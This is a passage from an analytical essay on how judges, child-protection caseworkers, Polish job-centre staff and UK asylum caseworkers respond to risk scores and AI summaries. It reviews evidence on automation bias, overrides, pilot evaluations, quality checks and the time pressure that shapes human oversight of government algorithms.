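Judges can also take a ready answer from another official. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Without the software, judges like these would depend just as much on another person.

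### Overrides made in minutes

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on risk scores or use them as mental shortcuts. The trial, the frequent overrides and the decline in Virginia all support this conclusion. Kentucky is a partial exception. A recommendation changed decisions there while giving judges little new information, though about half of the defendants it covered still did not get lenient bail.

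None of these studies varied how many cases a judge had or how much time each case got. Imai and colleagues varied whether the judge saw a score, Albright compared decisions before and after a law, and Angelova and colleagues compared judges with one another. Their results show how judges responded to a tool at the court's existing pace. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, in research on automation bias, workload affects how people respond to a machine's advice, and they call for more research on what drives judges' responses.

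Judges already tended to decide quickly. In Kentucky, they took a few minutes by phone. In the mid-Atlantic city, hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from the jail. The judge typically asked no questions, the prosecutor almost never attended, and the public defender offered only perfunctory information.

These judges had very little time and still overrode the tool in nearly one case in five, which fits poorly with the premise that people who are short of time accept a machine's answer. But the overrides are weak evidence of careful thought, since most of the judges would have done better to follow the recommendations. They seem to have relied on their own habits, such as distrust of an out-of-state address. It is unknown whether another ten minutes would have led them to better reasons.

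Most of these judges do not meet the definition of a rubber stamp, because they reacted to facts in the report, though often badly. The hearing is harder to defend. If the judge has decided before it starts, nothing the defendant or the public defender says is likely to change the outcome, even if the judge is independent of the software.

Kentucky has tried automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offences, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that this reduced the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests did not change significantly.

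Courts could test the effect of time pressure directly, without a new tool, by randomly giving some bail hearings 15 minutes instead of five, then checking whether judges overrode the score more often and whether more of the overrides were right. A cheaper study could use the Dane County records to check whether the printout influenced judges more on the days when they had the most cases. Because scores were assigned at random by case number, a difference between busy and quiet days would be good evidence that workload changes how much judges rely on the score, provided that busy days did not also bring a different kind of case.

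## Caseworkers and risk scores

Bail judges can depart from a risk score without anyone's permission, whereas caseworkers have managers who can question or reverse their decisions. Even so, caseworkers in American child protection have mostly not followed scores more closely than judges do. In Polish job centres, though, staff changed almost none of the categories that a computer gave to unemployed people.

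### The decision to investigate a family

When a teacher, doctor or relative reports suspected abuse or neglect, a child-protection agency must decide whether to investigate, a step called screening. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than seven million American children a year come to the agencies' attention this way. Agencies investigate about half of the reports. If they wrongly close a report, a child may be badly hurt or killed. An unnecessary investigation burdens the family and often stigmatizes it.

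Screening staff know what the caller said and can look up the family's history, but the score uses only the history. In Douglas County, Colorado, software uses 460 facts from records of earlier reports and public benefits to predict whether the agency will remove the child from home within 24 months, and gives a score from 1 to 20. When Eiermann and colleagues collected their data, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance.

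The software does not read the new report, so a child who arrives at school with a broken arm could score 1 if the family has no record. Staff must also decide whether the allegation meets the state's legal standard for stepping in, and the score predicts something else, so a team that ignores a score of 19 is not necessarily making a mistake.

Agencies also differ in what they require of staff who disagree with a score. Douglas County told its teams that no score obliged them to do anything. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced its tool in 2016, the highest scores meant an investigation by default, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without one.

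### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County created a natural experiment when the system miscalculated some inputs and, for a time, displayed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared both the displayed and correct scores with the staff's decisions. Staff followed the displayed score less often when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

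Reviewer C in the earlier example, who picked overrides at random, would have followed correctly calculated and miscalculated scores equally often. The Allegheny staff did not, so they were evidently responding to the facts. They could have done this without noticing the fault, since they had heard the allegation and could see the family's records. But a correctly calculated score can still mislead, and the comparison does not show how well staff handled such scores.

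### What the teams said to each other

Douglas County screens reports in small teams, and it showed the score to only some of them in a randomised trial of its new tool. The county also filmed meetings, and Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 of them, covering 207 reports. Their evidence is therefore what caseworkers said at the time rather than what they later remembered.

The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, though some reports took one minute and others took 40. They spent about three minutes reading the family's history and four and a half reading about the new allegation, then discussed the report for about three. They were supposed to open the score only after this discussion.

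By that point the caseworkers usually had an answer. If the score matched it, they said so and went on to the next report without ever questioning the score. Middling scores frustrated them. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what to do with it. The screen also showed the share of children removed at each score, which would have let a team set its own cut-off, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

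When a score clashed with their view, caseworkers mostly explained why the software was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to old history or to a parent's drinking, or that it could not take into account that a family was already seeing a social worker. Some of these explanations were sound, because the tool does leave out the current allegation, but others were guesses. Several caseworkers assumed the score counted parents' criminal records, which it did not, and some admitted they hadn't read the training materials.

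Caseworkers can find an explanation of this kind for almost any unwelcome score, so it is hard to tell a good objection from a convenient one. Accepting the scores that match their own judgement and explaining away the rest also looks like selective adherence, although Eiermann and colleagues did not test whether stereotypes played a part.

They found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a physical abuse report, saw a score of 16, and reconsidered whether the child's cuts could have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about closing a sexual abuse report about a child who already had an open case, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case. The two changes do not give a rate of 1%, because the 207 reports include some that teams discussed without a score.

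A statistical check gave a similar but less conclusive result. Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 0.98, which is not significantly different from no effect. There were so few reports that a ten-point rise could have done anything from cutting the odds by about 60% to raising them by about 80%. The wider trial provides better evidence. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with the score investigated slightly more of the high-risk reports and were no less likely to close the low-risk ones.

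The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study them. They might have deferred more to a tool they had used for years, or less.

### Mornings with a score, afternoons without

Another county, in the western United States, introduced a very similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limit in its computer system, teams that met in the morning could see the score and teams that met in the afternoon could not. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this accident to study about 130,000 records, each covering one child in one report. (Vaithianathan works at the research centre that helped to build the Douglas County tool.)

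A supervisor and up to three caseworkers had an hour for as many as four reports, or about 15 minutes each. They could close a report, send it for an informal assessment or open a formal investigation. The supervisor could show the score but did not have to.

The natural way to use such an accident is to calculate

effect = (morning rate after − morning rate before) − (afternoon rate after − afternoon rate before)

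The subtraction removes any lasting difference between mornings and afternoons. This matters because after the launch the morning teams took up 48% of reports and the afternoon teams 37%, and the two sessions received somewhat different kinds of report. Haim and Vaithianathan concede that they could not do the calculation because the county's timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon sessions before the launch. They relied instead on regressions that adjust for the supervisor, the date, the type of allegation and other recorded facts.

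The table shows the estimated differences, in percentage points, in the share of reports that teams took up, based on their fullest regressions. The first column of figures compares reports where the supervisor used the score with those where the supervisor did not. The second compares reports where the score was available with those where it was not.

| Risk label | Score used | Score available |
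|---|---|---|
| Very low | −1.8 | −3.7 |
| Low | −9.1 | −4.0 |
| Medium | −8.6 | −2.2 |
| High | −4.2 | +4.8 |
| Very high | −1.7 | +1.6 |

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the tool led teams to take up fewer low-risk reports and had no effect on riskier ones. The first column fits that conclusion better than the second, but the second is probably the fairer comparison. Supervisors chose when to use the score, perhaps for the cases they found hardest, whereas its availability depended on the timetable. The second column suggests that teams took up more of the reports labelled high risk when the score was available. Several of these differences could be due to chance.

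The same study also compared reports just on either side of the line between two risk labels, where the families are nearly identical but get different labels. Most of these lines made no difference, but crossing from orange to red, the top category, raised both the share of reports that teams took up and the share they formally investigated.

This matches the findings from Douglas County, where both changed decisions were moves towards investigating after a high score, and the wider trial found a shift in the same direction. High scores seem to have some influence on caseworkers, and more than low scores do. Fear of blame would explain this, since a caseworker could be blamed for closing the file of a child who scored 20 and later died. In one Douglas County meeting, caseworkers worried that a report's score might lead a supervisor to reverse their decision to close it.

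In the western county, the effects started small and faded over time, although supervisors used the tool more. Teams may have learned to predict what it would show, or they may have got used to looking at it and carrying on as before.

Ignoring the score might still lead to worse decisions. In the western county, the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. That comparison favours the tool, because it was built to predict removals and the teams have to decide something else. A field trial by Grimon and Mills provides stronger evidence. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, giving screening staff a similar tool made the agency's interventions more accurate and reduced the number of child injuries that hospitals recorded.

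### The Polish profiling system

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in profile I could get help finding a vacancy and, if there was a good reason, some other services. People in profile III could get little more than a few special programmes, which hardly existed in practice.

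The software used a questionnaire of 24 items. It filled in eight, such as age and education, from existing records, and a caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning the person seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points, compared the totals with fixed cut-offs and proposed a profile. The caseworker could accept this profile without giving a reason, but had to give one to choose another.

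Caseworkers accepted 99.4% of jobseekers' profiles by one count and corrected fewer than 4% by another. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many jobseekers out of the programmes and left them no right of appeal.

The staff did not particularly trust the tool, although these figures look like automation bias on a national scale. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and found that caseworkers were reluctant to overrule the algorithm even though they were critical of it. They trace the reluctance to an ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance of the staff, local managers' interpretation of the rules, and working conditions. Caseworkers also differed in how responsible they felt for the decision.

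Earlier research on over-reliance on machines focused on the limits of human thinking. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues more generally that policy, organisation, professional standards and the technology itself also determine whether frontline staff can oversee a system. Interviews are good evidence that staff had such reasons for not overriding the system, but they cannot show how many overrides each reason prevented.

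Caseworkers could also disagree with the software by choosing answers to steer its result, and some did. Suppose a caseworker thinks that a woman would benefit from a training course but expects the software to put her in profile III. The caseworker can go back to the question about what she would do to improve her chances of work and tick a more promising answer. The software then proposes profile II, the caseworker accepts it, and the case is recorded as agreement. An agreement rate of 96% or more therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how often the computer decided alone.

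It is also unclear what a correct profile would have been. The law called for help suited to each person's needs, but the labour ministry adjusted the points and cut-offs until about 60% of people fell into profile II and 20% into each of the others. It later changed the targets to 70% for profile II and 15% for each of the others, which it estimated would affect the profiles of hundreds of thousands of people. A caseworker who moved someone into profile II because she needed training was therefore working against a formula that the ministry had designed to limit how many people were placed in that profile.

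Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the wrong kind of legal act set out what personal data the system could use. The government withdrew the system the next year.

### Overrides as a limited budget

If each override costs effort or attracts attention, a caseworker can't afford one every time the computer seems wrong. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model this as a budget. A caseworker has a fixed number of overrides to spend over a series of cases and sees how much good an override would do in the case at hand. The best policy is to use one only if

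gain now ≥ value of keeping the override for later

In an invented example, a caseworker has one override and two clients left. For each client, there is a 50% chance that the computer is right and an override would achieve nothing. Otherwise, an override is equally likely to benefit the client by 2 or 10 points. Saving the override for the second client is worth an average of 0.5 × 6 = 3 points. The caseworker should therefore use it on the first client if that client would gain 10 points, but accept the computer's mistake if the gain would be 2. An outsider who saw only the accepted mistake might think the caseworker was inattentive.

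If every gain were twice as large, the value of waiting would also double, and the caseworker would behave as before. Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which implies that staff on a fixed budget would not override more often just because every case mattered more. To override more often, they would need a larger budget or overrides that used less of it.

The evidence for the model is indirect. Pokharel and colleagues tested it on records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, when caseworkers had no scoring tool. They reconstructed a typical rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides. When the rule assigned a household to longer-term housing, the odds that caseworkers sent it to a basic shelter instead were about 5% lower for each longer-term place that had opened in the previous week. That fits the idea that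 people use their discretion more generously when they give up less by doing so, but it doesn't show how caseworkers respond to a recommendation on a screen. Polish caseworkers also had no formal limit on overrides. If the model applies to them, the limits were their own time and their managers' patience.

### Comparing the settings

| | Allegheny County | Douglas County | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
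| Who decides | Hotline staff | A team, after discussion | One caseworker |
| What the tool provides | A score, with investigation as the default at the top | A score | A category |
| Facts the tool lacks | The new allegation | The new allegation and local knowledge | Whatever the questionnaire leaves out |
| What it takes to disagree | A supervisor's approval at the top scores | Nothing formal | A written reason |
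| What staff did | Followed wrong scores less often than right ones | Rarely changed their minds | Changed fewer than 4% of categories |

The last row comes from measurements, but no study varied any one of the other rows while holding the rest constant. Any explanation of the contrast is therefore an inference, though some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

Lack of time alone probably does not make people defer to a risk score. The American teams had only 12 to 15 minutes per report, and the mid-Atlantic bail judges often overrode their tool in even shorter hearings. Polish job centres were short of staff, but a caseworker who had to get 16 answers from each person may have spent as long on a case as a Douglas County team did.

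Haim and Vaithianathan think that automation bias is less likely when a group discusses every report. In the Douglas County transcripts, colleagues gave one another reasons to dismiss a score, but both of the changes began when one person spoke up after seeing it. The order of events may matter as much as the number of people, because those teams had formed a view before they saw the score and, like people in the laboratory studies, tended to keep their first answer.

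Access to outside information is a more plausible explanation. An American screener always has important information that the software lacks, namely what the caller has just reported. A Polish caseworker learned about the client largely from the interview, which consisted of the scored questionnaire. A caseworker who disagreed with the result was often disagreeing with how the ministry had weighted the same answers.

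The workarounds give the most direct support to the explanation based on the burden of overriding. A caseworker with automation bias would have no reason to adjust the answers to get a different profile. Staff who did so had formed their own judgement and acted on it, but avoided the official override. In Douglas County, a score of 12 recommends no action, so a team could ignore it without an override, a justification or a visible disagreement on the file.

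A formal hurdle does not always stop people, though. Allegheny staff overrode wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval. Asking a supervisor who can hear the facts of a case may be easier than entering a reason into a system that managers monitor, but nobody has compared the two.

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could make a tool more influential by presuming that every high-risk report deserves a response unless the team records its reasons for closing it. This would protect children if teams are mostly wrong when they disagree with the score. But if teams often disagree because they know facts that the software lacks, it would send investigators to families who do not need them. A fall in the number of overrides would not show which was happening.

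## AI summaries and the use of the time they save

A caseworker who sees a risk score of 16 can disagree with it, as the teams in Douglas County often did. An AI summary of an interview contains no score and recommends no outcome, so the caseworker has nothing to override and managers have no agreement rate to measure. The summary can still affect the decision by influencing which facts the caseworker has in mind.

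A wrong fact in a summary is easier to catch than a missing one. A wrong year for our Iranian claimant's arrest may contradict another document, but if his brother's arrest is missing, nothing on the page looks wrong. The caseworker can find the omission only by reading the transcript or remembering the interview.

For many caseworkers, the summary is mainly a reminder of an interview they conducted themselves. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports a survey that the independent immigration inspectorate ran in July 2025. Of the 252 caseworkers who answered, 73% said they always or often use a model in which the person who interviews the claimant also decides the claim.

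Someone who takes over a colleague's file has no such memory, and handovers must be common in an office with high turnover. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 asylum caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. The rate fell to 22% in the year to December 2025, according to Ridley (2026) in *Letter from the Second Permanent Secretary at the Home Office*.

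The Home Office's search assistant can also leave things out. It condenses country notes that are themselves summaries of longer reports, so Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls its answers summaries of summaries. Open Rights Group is a digital-rights organisation campaigning for the suspension of both tools. If a country note mentions that the police arrest activists' relatives but the assistant's answer does not, a caseworker might find the brother's arrest implausible even after reading about it in the transcript.

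### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in two asylum offices, using different offices for each.

| | Interview summariser | Search assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 each time | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
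| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The summariser cut the time spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. The search assistant saved 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while the caseworker was writing the decision. Together the tools might save an hour per case, but nobody tested them together. The caseworkers also recorded their own times, and the Home Office picked available offices rather than typical ones.

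Reviewers examined a sample of decisions from each group and found similar proportions acceptable. They did not attribute any of the failures to the summariser. This suggests that the summariser did no large harm to the quality of decisions, but smaller harm could have gone undetected. By a rough calculation, a gap of 11 percentage points between the groups could have been due to chance even if the reviewers had checked every logged case in the summariser pilot.

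The quality check also covered only summaries that had already passed an inspection. Specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot therefore cannot show what caseworkers would have done with the faulty summaries.

The summaries did not indicate where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. To check one sentence, a caseworker might have to search fifty pages. References would help caseworkers check the facts in a summary more quickly, but would not help them find facts it omits.

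Caseworkers had mixed opinions of the summariser. Only 26 of the first 60 users answered the survey. About three-quarters of them said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information, and 23%, or about six people, were not fully confident in it.

The Home Office looked for over-reliance by interviewing users, including 11 in the summariser pilot. None of those 11 thought the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because a caseworker who never learns that the summary left out a fact has no reason to report that the omission affected their decision. The medical experiments described earlier used a better method, giving doctors advice with planted errors and measuring their answers. The Home Office could similarly remove an important fact from some summaries of practice files and count how many caseworkers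 still mention it in their decisions.

Its evaluation recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and carrying out a full evaluation afterwards.

### Checks since the rollout

Caseworkers received training on the search assistant before its full rollout in July 2025, but the department had no standard operating procedure for its use, as Norris told Parliament. The summariser became operational on 27 April 2026.

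*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 of the new summaries between April and July 2026 and failed 45 of them (22%). Specialists then rechecked 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and failed 30, or 15% of the original 203. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the specialists may have applied a different standard.

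The marking scheme gives little weight to omissions. A summary fails if the specialist finds it unhelpful for getting an overview of the case or scores it 2 or less for consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary leaves out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not make it fail. A specialist could still call a summary unhelpful because it omits the brother's arrest, but it might well pass if it gives an otherwise clear account of the claimant's own arrest.

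Critics have emphasised how few summaries the specialists checked. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* puts the share at 0.3%. That figure relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Britain made about 9,000 first asylum decisions a month in 2025, so the true share may be higher.

A random sample of 203 summaries is enough to estimate a 22% failure rate to within about six percentage points, however small a share of the total it is. But checking so few summaries cannot protect individual claimants. If the sample is representative, specialists would have failed roughly one in five of the summaries they never saw, and caseworkers have to catch those problems. Caseworkers can report faults to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months.

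The search assistant now gets less scrutiny than the summariser. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. (EIN, the Electronic Immigration Network, publishes immigration law and news.)

Claimants are best placed to notice an omission because they know what they said. They can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office does not show them the summary or tell them that it used AI.

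### Reading everything and still saving time

The Home Office's main defence is that a human makes every decision. A spokesperson told WIRED in October 2026 that trained caseworkers decide the claims and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Ministers also point to routine quality checks and the rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence.

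In March 2026 Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. The opinion argues that the promise to read everything is hard to reconcile with the promised time savings. If caseworkers must read the whole transcript carefully to check the summary, it is difficult to see how they save time. If they do save time, they are probably relying on the summary in place of some of the transcript, which the lawyers suspect is happening. The lawyers also think that failing to tell claimants about the tools is likely to be unlawful.

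The same opinion accepts that no problem arises if a caseworker uses a summary and also properly considers all the source material. This is possible in principle. A reader who already knows the outline of a story can follow a transcript more quickly, and a caseworker who did the interview may only need to find a few passages again. A caseworker could also spend less time searching country notes and still read just as much of the relevant passage.

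The pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts, and it is uncertain whether caseworkers read the same pages faster or read fewer of them. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages caseworkers open and for how long. The legal opinion recommends this kind of audit trail, which would show that a page had been open but not whether the caseworker had thought about it.

The opinion also suggests an index of the transcript paragraphs that deal with particular subjects, such as torture. An index can omit a paragraph just as a summary can omit a fact. But the caseworker still has to go to the transcript for the content, and someone who turns to paragraph 34 may notice the brother's arrest in paragraph 35. The opinion cites 2024 research in which language models gave too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text. GPT-4o, the model behind both tools, also dates from 2024.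 If the summariser has the same weakness, it is most likely to omit facts from the middle of the interview.

The borders inspectorate may examine the tools. A campaigner for Open Rights Group told WIRED that the inspectorate has asked the group for information while it chooses its inspection topics for next year.

### Targets and decision quality

How carefully caseworkers read the transcript depends partly on how much time they have, and asylum caseworkers were under pressure before the summariser arrived. The inspectorate's 2021 and 2023 reports both described a "relentless" focus on productivity that damaged morale and left staff feeling that managers cared more about quantity than quality. The 2021 inspection also found that interviewers did not explore important facts adequately. The 2023 inspection took place during a drive to clear the older claims, whose number fell by 82% between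 June 2022 and November 2023. Inspectors raised concerns about how the drive's methods might affect the quality of decisions.

The next inspection, from June to December 2025, focused on quality. The Home Office grades a sample of its decisions, and its target is for 75% to reach a satisfactory standard, with only minor errors. Between July 2019 and December 2020, caseworkers met the target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. The table gives the inspectors' calculations for later periods, the last two of which overlap.

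| Decisions sampled | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory, outcome probably right | Unsatisfactory, outcome probably wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 – March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 – March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 – October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

Quality was improving by 2025 but remained far below its earlier level. The share of decisions whose outcome was probably wrong hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from decisions that would probably have had the right outcome anyway, but better reasoning still helps claimants understand a refusal and decide whether to appeal.

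These grades are less reliable than they appear. The Home Office calculated that 62% of decisions in the last period were satisfactory, while the inspectors calculated 54% and could not reconcile the two figures. In August and September 2025 a central team looked at 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence to support a decision. Tuckett calls those grants likely to be incorrect, though some of the claimants may have been refugees whose cases nobody had examined properly. The exercise was small, but it illustrates that hurried decisions do not always go against the claimant.

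Tuckett attributes the poor quality to managers' focus on productivity, rushed recruitment with lower entry standards, compressed training, the way interviews were organised, and weak quality control. He does not list AI as a cause, and describes its use in asylum work as in its infancy. The summariser became operational only after the inspection. Only 38% of the caseworkers surveyed had used the search assistant, and 2% the summariser. However, inspectors found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

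The time limit on interviews probably causes more omissions than any summariser. If the interviewer cuts our claimant off before he mentions his brother, even a perfect summary will leave the brother out. In 2023 the Home Office introduced a two-hour standard for the main asylum interview, and it later added an optional half-hour extension. More than three-quarters of surveyed caseworkers disagreed that two hours was enough. Inspectors who examined interview files found caseworkers asking claimants to limit their answers and failing to explore important facts.

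Short interviews can also take up more time later. When interviews had no time limit, as the 2021 inspection found, only 2.1% led to a further interview. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7% did. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 its rules had allowed at least two and a half hours, and up to three where necessary, and that the average interview took two hours and one minute. If a further interview also takes two hours, a rate of 17.7% adds about 21 minutes to the average case, nearly as much as the summariser saves.

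### Who gets the saved hour

Suppose a caseworker has 37 hours a week for cases that take 12 hours each, and AI tools save one hour per case. Her manager can keep her caseload target the same or raise it enough to use up all the time saved. The table gives weekly averages, since a case can run from one week into the next.

| | No tools | Tools, same target | Tools, higher target |
|---|---|---|---|
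| Cases completed | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Hours needed for each case | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Hours spent on cases | 37 | 34 | 37 |
| Hours left for checking | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If the target stays the same, the caseworker has about three free hours a week. She can spend an extra hour on each case, checking the summary against the transcript or letting the claimant talk for longer. If the target rises, the office completes about 9% more cases and claimants wait less, but she spends an hour less on each case. Whether the quality of her work suffers depends on whether she used to spend that hour searching for documents or thinking about them.

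The manager could also split the saving. At 11.5 hours per case, the caseworker would complete 3.2 cases a week and have half an hour to check each summary. But a manager who prefers whole numbers might round the target up to four cases a week, which leaves 9.25 hours for each. The tools account for one hour of that cut, so the caseworker has to save the other 1 hour 45 minutes, and an obvious way to do so is to skip some of the reading that nobody sees.

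British caseworkers have been averaging about 13 decisions a quarter, or one a week. If each decision takes about 37 hours of paid time, saving an hour on each would increase output by less than 3%. Across 2,000 caseworkers, that would be roughly 700 more decisions a quarter, which is useful but would not greatly reduce the backlog.

The Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no main asylum office was meeting its quality target. The rollout of the search assistant finished that month, though the inspectors do not connect the two events. In their survey, 86% of caseworkers disagreed that targets were at the right level, and only about a quarter said they regularly met them. The survey may overrepresent unhappy staff because participation was voluntary. Senior managers told the inspectors that the targets were achievable and that quality and quantity mattered equally.

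Pay can also encourage caseworkers to spend saved time on more decisions. In November 2025 Norris told Parliament that the Home Office had introduced a short-term scheme to reward caseworkers who exceeded their targets while following the quality rules. Under such a scheme, a caseworker who spends a saved hour rereading a transcript may miss out on a reward, even if her manager never raises the target.

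The inspectorate recommended making quality a priority again, alongside productivity, and the Home Office accepted all three of the report's recommendations, according to EIN's *Five reports by independent immigration inspector published*. One way to follow that advice would be to decide, before introducing the next tool, how much of the time it saves will go to checking.

So far the national figures show no increase in output. Open Rights Group calculated that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%, as EIN reports. This does not show that the summariser slowed caseworkers down, because the queue was much shorter than the year before, which may have left fewer straightforward claims, and the number or experience of staff may also have changed. Caseworkers could also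 be taking longer because they are being more careful. To measure the tool's effect on working time, the Home Office would have to compare similar caseworkers with and without it, as it did in 2024, but on a larger scale and without removing the faulty summaries.

### Disability claims and the Crown Court

American disability claims also involve long files that few people have time to read in full. Examiners make the first decisions based on medical evidence, and judges hear appeals. AI tools now help staff find evidence in medical records. In 2026 output per examiner and per judge rose while staffing fell, but this may be because the remaining staff spent less time on each case rather than because the tools helped.

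Output per person can rise while a service gets slower. If ten examiners decide 100 claims a week and two of them leave, the other eight might hurry and decide 95. Output per examiner rises from 10 to almost 12, but the office decides fewer claims and the queue grows faster. A tool that finds the right page in a thick medical file could help those eight keep up without being less careful. But if it misses the only page that records a seizure, the examiner faces the same problem as a caseworker with an incomplete interview summary.

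In June 2026 the British government announced AI assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases in England and Wales. An omission may be easier to catch there than in an asylum case, because the prosecution and the defence can each point out at a hearing that the judge has overlooked a document. An asylum caseworker reads the summary alone, and the claimant learns only the final decision. The Open Rights Group opinion makes a similar distinction, accepting that summaries of long correspondence could be very useful to a judge managing a case, partly because the lawyers can correct any misunderstanding.

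This safeguard depends on lawyers having read the file themselves. If the judge, the prosecutor and an overloaded defender all rely on summaries from similar software, they may all miss the same fact. Like the asylum manager, the court also has to choose how to use the time saved. It can give a judge an extra hour to read or fill the hour with another hearing.

### Appeals and complaints written with AI

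People outside the agency can use AI as well. A chatbot can draft an appeal or a complaint in minutes, but an official still has to read it, check its claims and reply. If the Home Office saves an hour on each decision and needs ten hours to respond to an appeal, one extra appeal for every ten decisions would use up the time saved. The extra work might also fall on the tribunal, which gets none of the time that caseworkers save.

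A single false citation can create a lot of work for a tribunal. In one British immigration appeal, EIN reports, a lawyer relied on a Court of Appeal decision, *Y (China)*, that did not exist. The judges gave him a copy of a recent High Court ruling on the misuse of AI and asked him to reconsider over lunch. After lunch he assured them, on the basis of "ChatGPT research", that the case was genuine. The tribunal told him to produce the judgment, but he handed in internet printouts instead. He later wrote that he had meant a different case, *YH (Iraq)*. Dealing with this one citation must have taken the tribunal considerably longer than the 23 minutes a caseworker's summariser saves.

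That lawyer's mistake does not show how common such appeals are, and a rise in appeals would not necessarily be bad. If our Iranian claimant cannot find a lawyer, a chatbot might help him explain that the refusal ignored his brother's arrest and point to the page of the transcript where he described it. The tribunal would then spend hours correcting an omission that the caseworker could have caught by reading that page.

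## Working conditions that make human review effective

Rules on government AI usually rely on an official to catch mistakes such as the missing arrest of our claimant's brother. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people have not shown they can catch such mistakes. He collected 41 laws, guidelines, court rulings and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None requires an agency to test, before using a tool, whether its staff can oversee it.

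### Green's case against oversight rules

Green first questions people's ability to oversee software. In most of the research he reviews, people follow bad advice, reject good advice, and do no better when the software's advice comes with an explanation. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, later asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system, and found that incorrect support affected their judgements. Green thinks the nature of the task partly explains the problem. An agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then asks them to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

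Green objects that a human reviewer makes a weak tool look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it changes no sentences, because it can only improve sentencing by changing some of them.

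The reviewer also takes the blame when the tool fails. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose such a system are more responsible than the detective who used it.

He would put the burden of proof on the agency. It must first show that the tool suits the decision, which depends on how reliable the tool is and how much discretion the decision needs:

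| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| Trustworthy tool | Mostly or only the tool | Mostly or only people |

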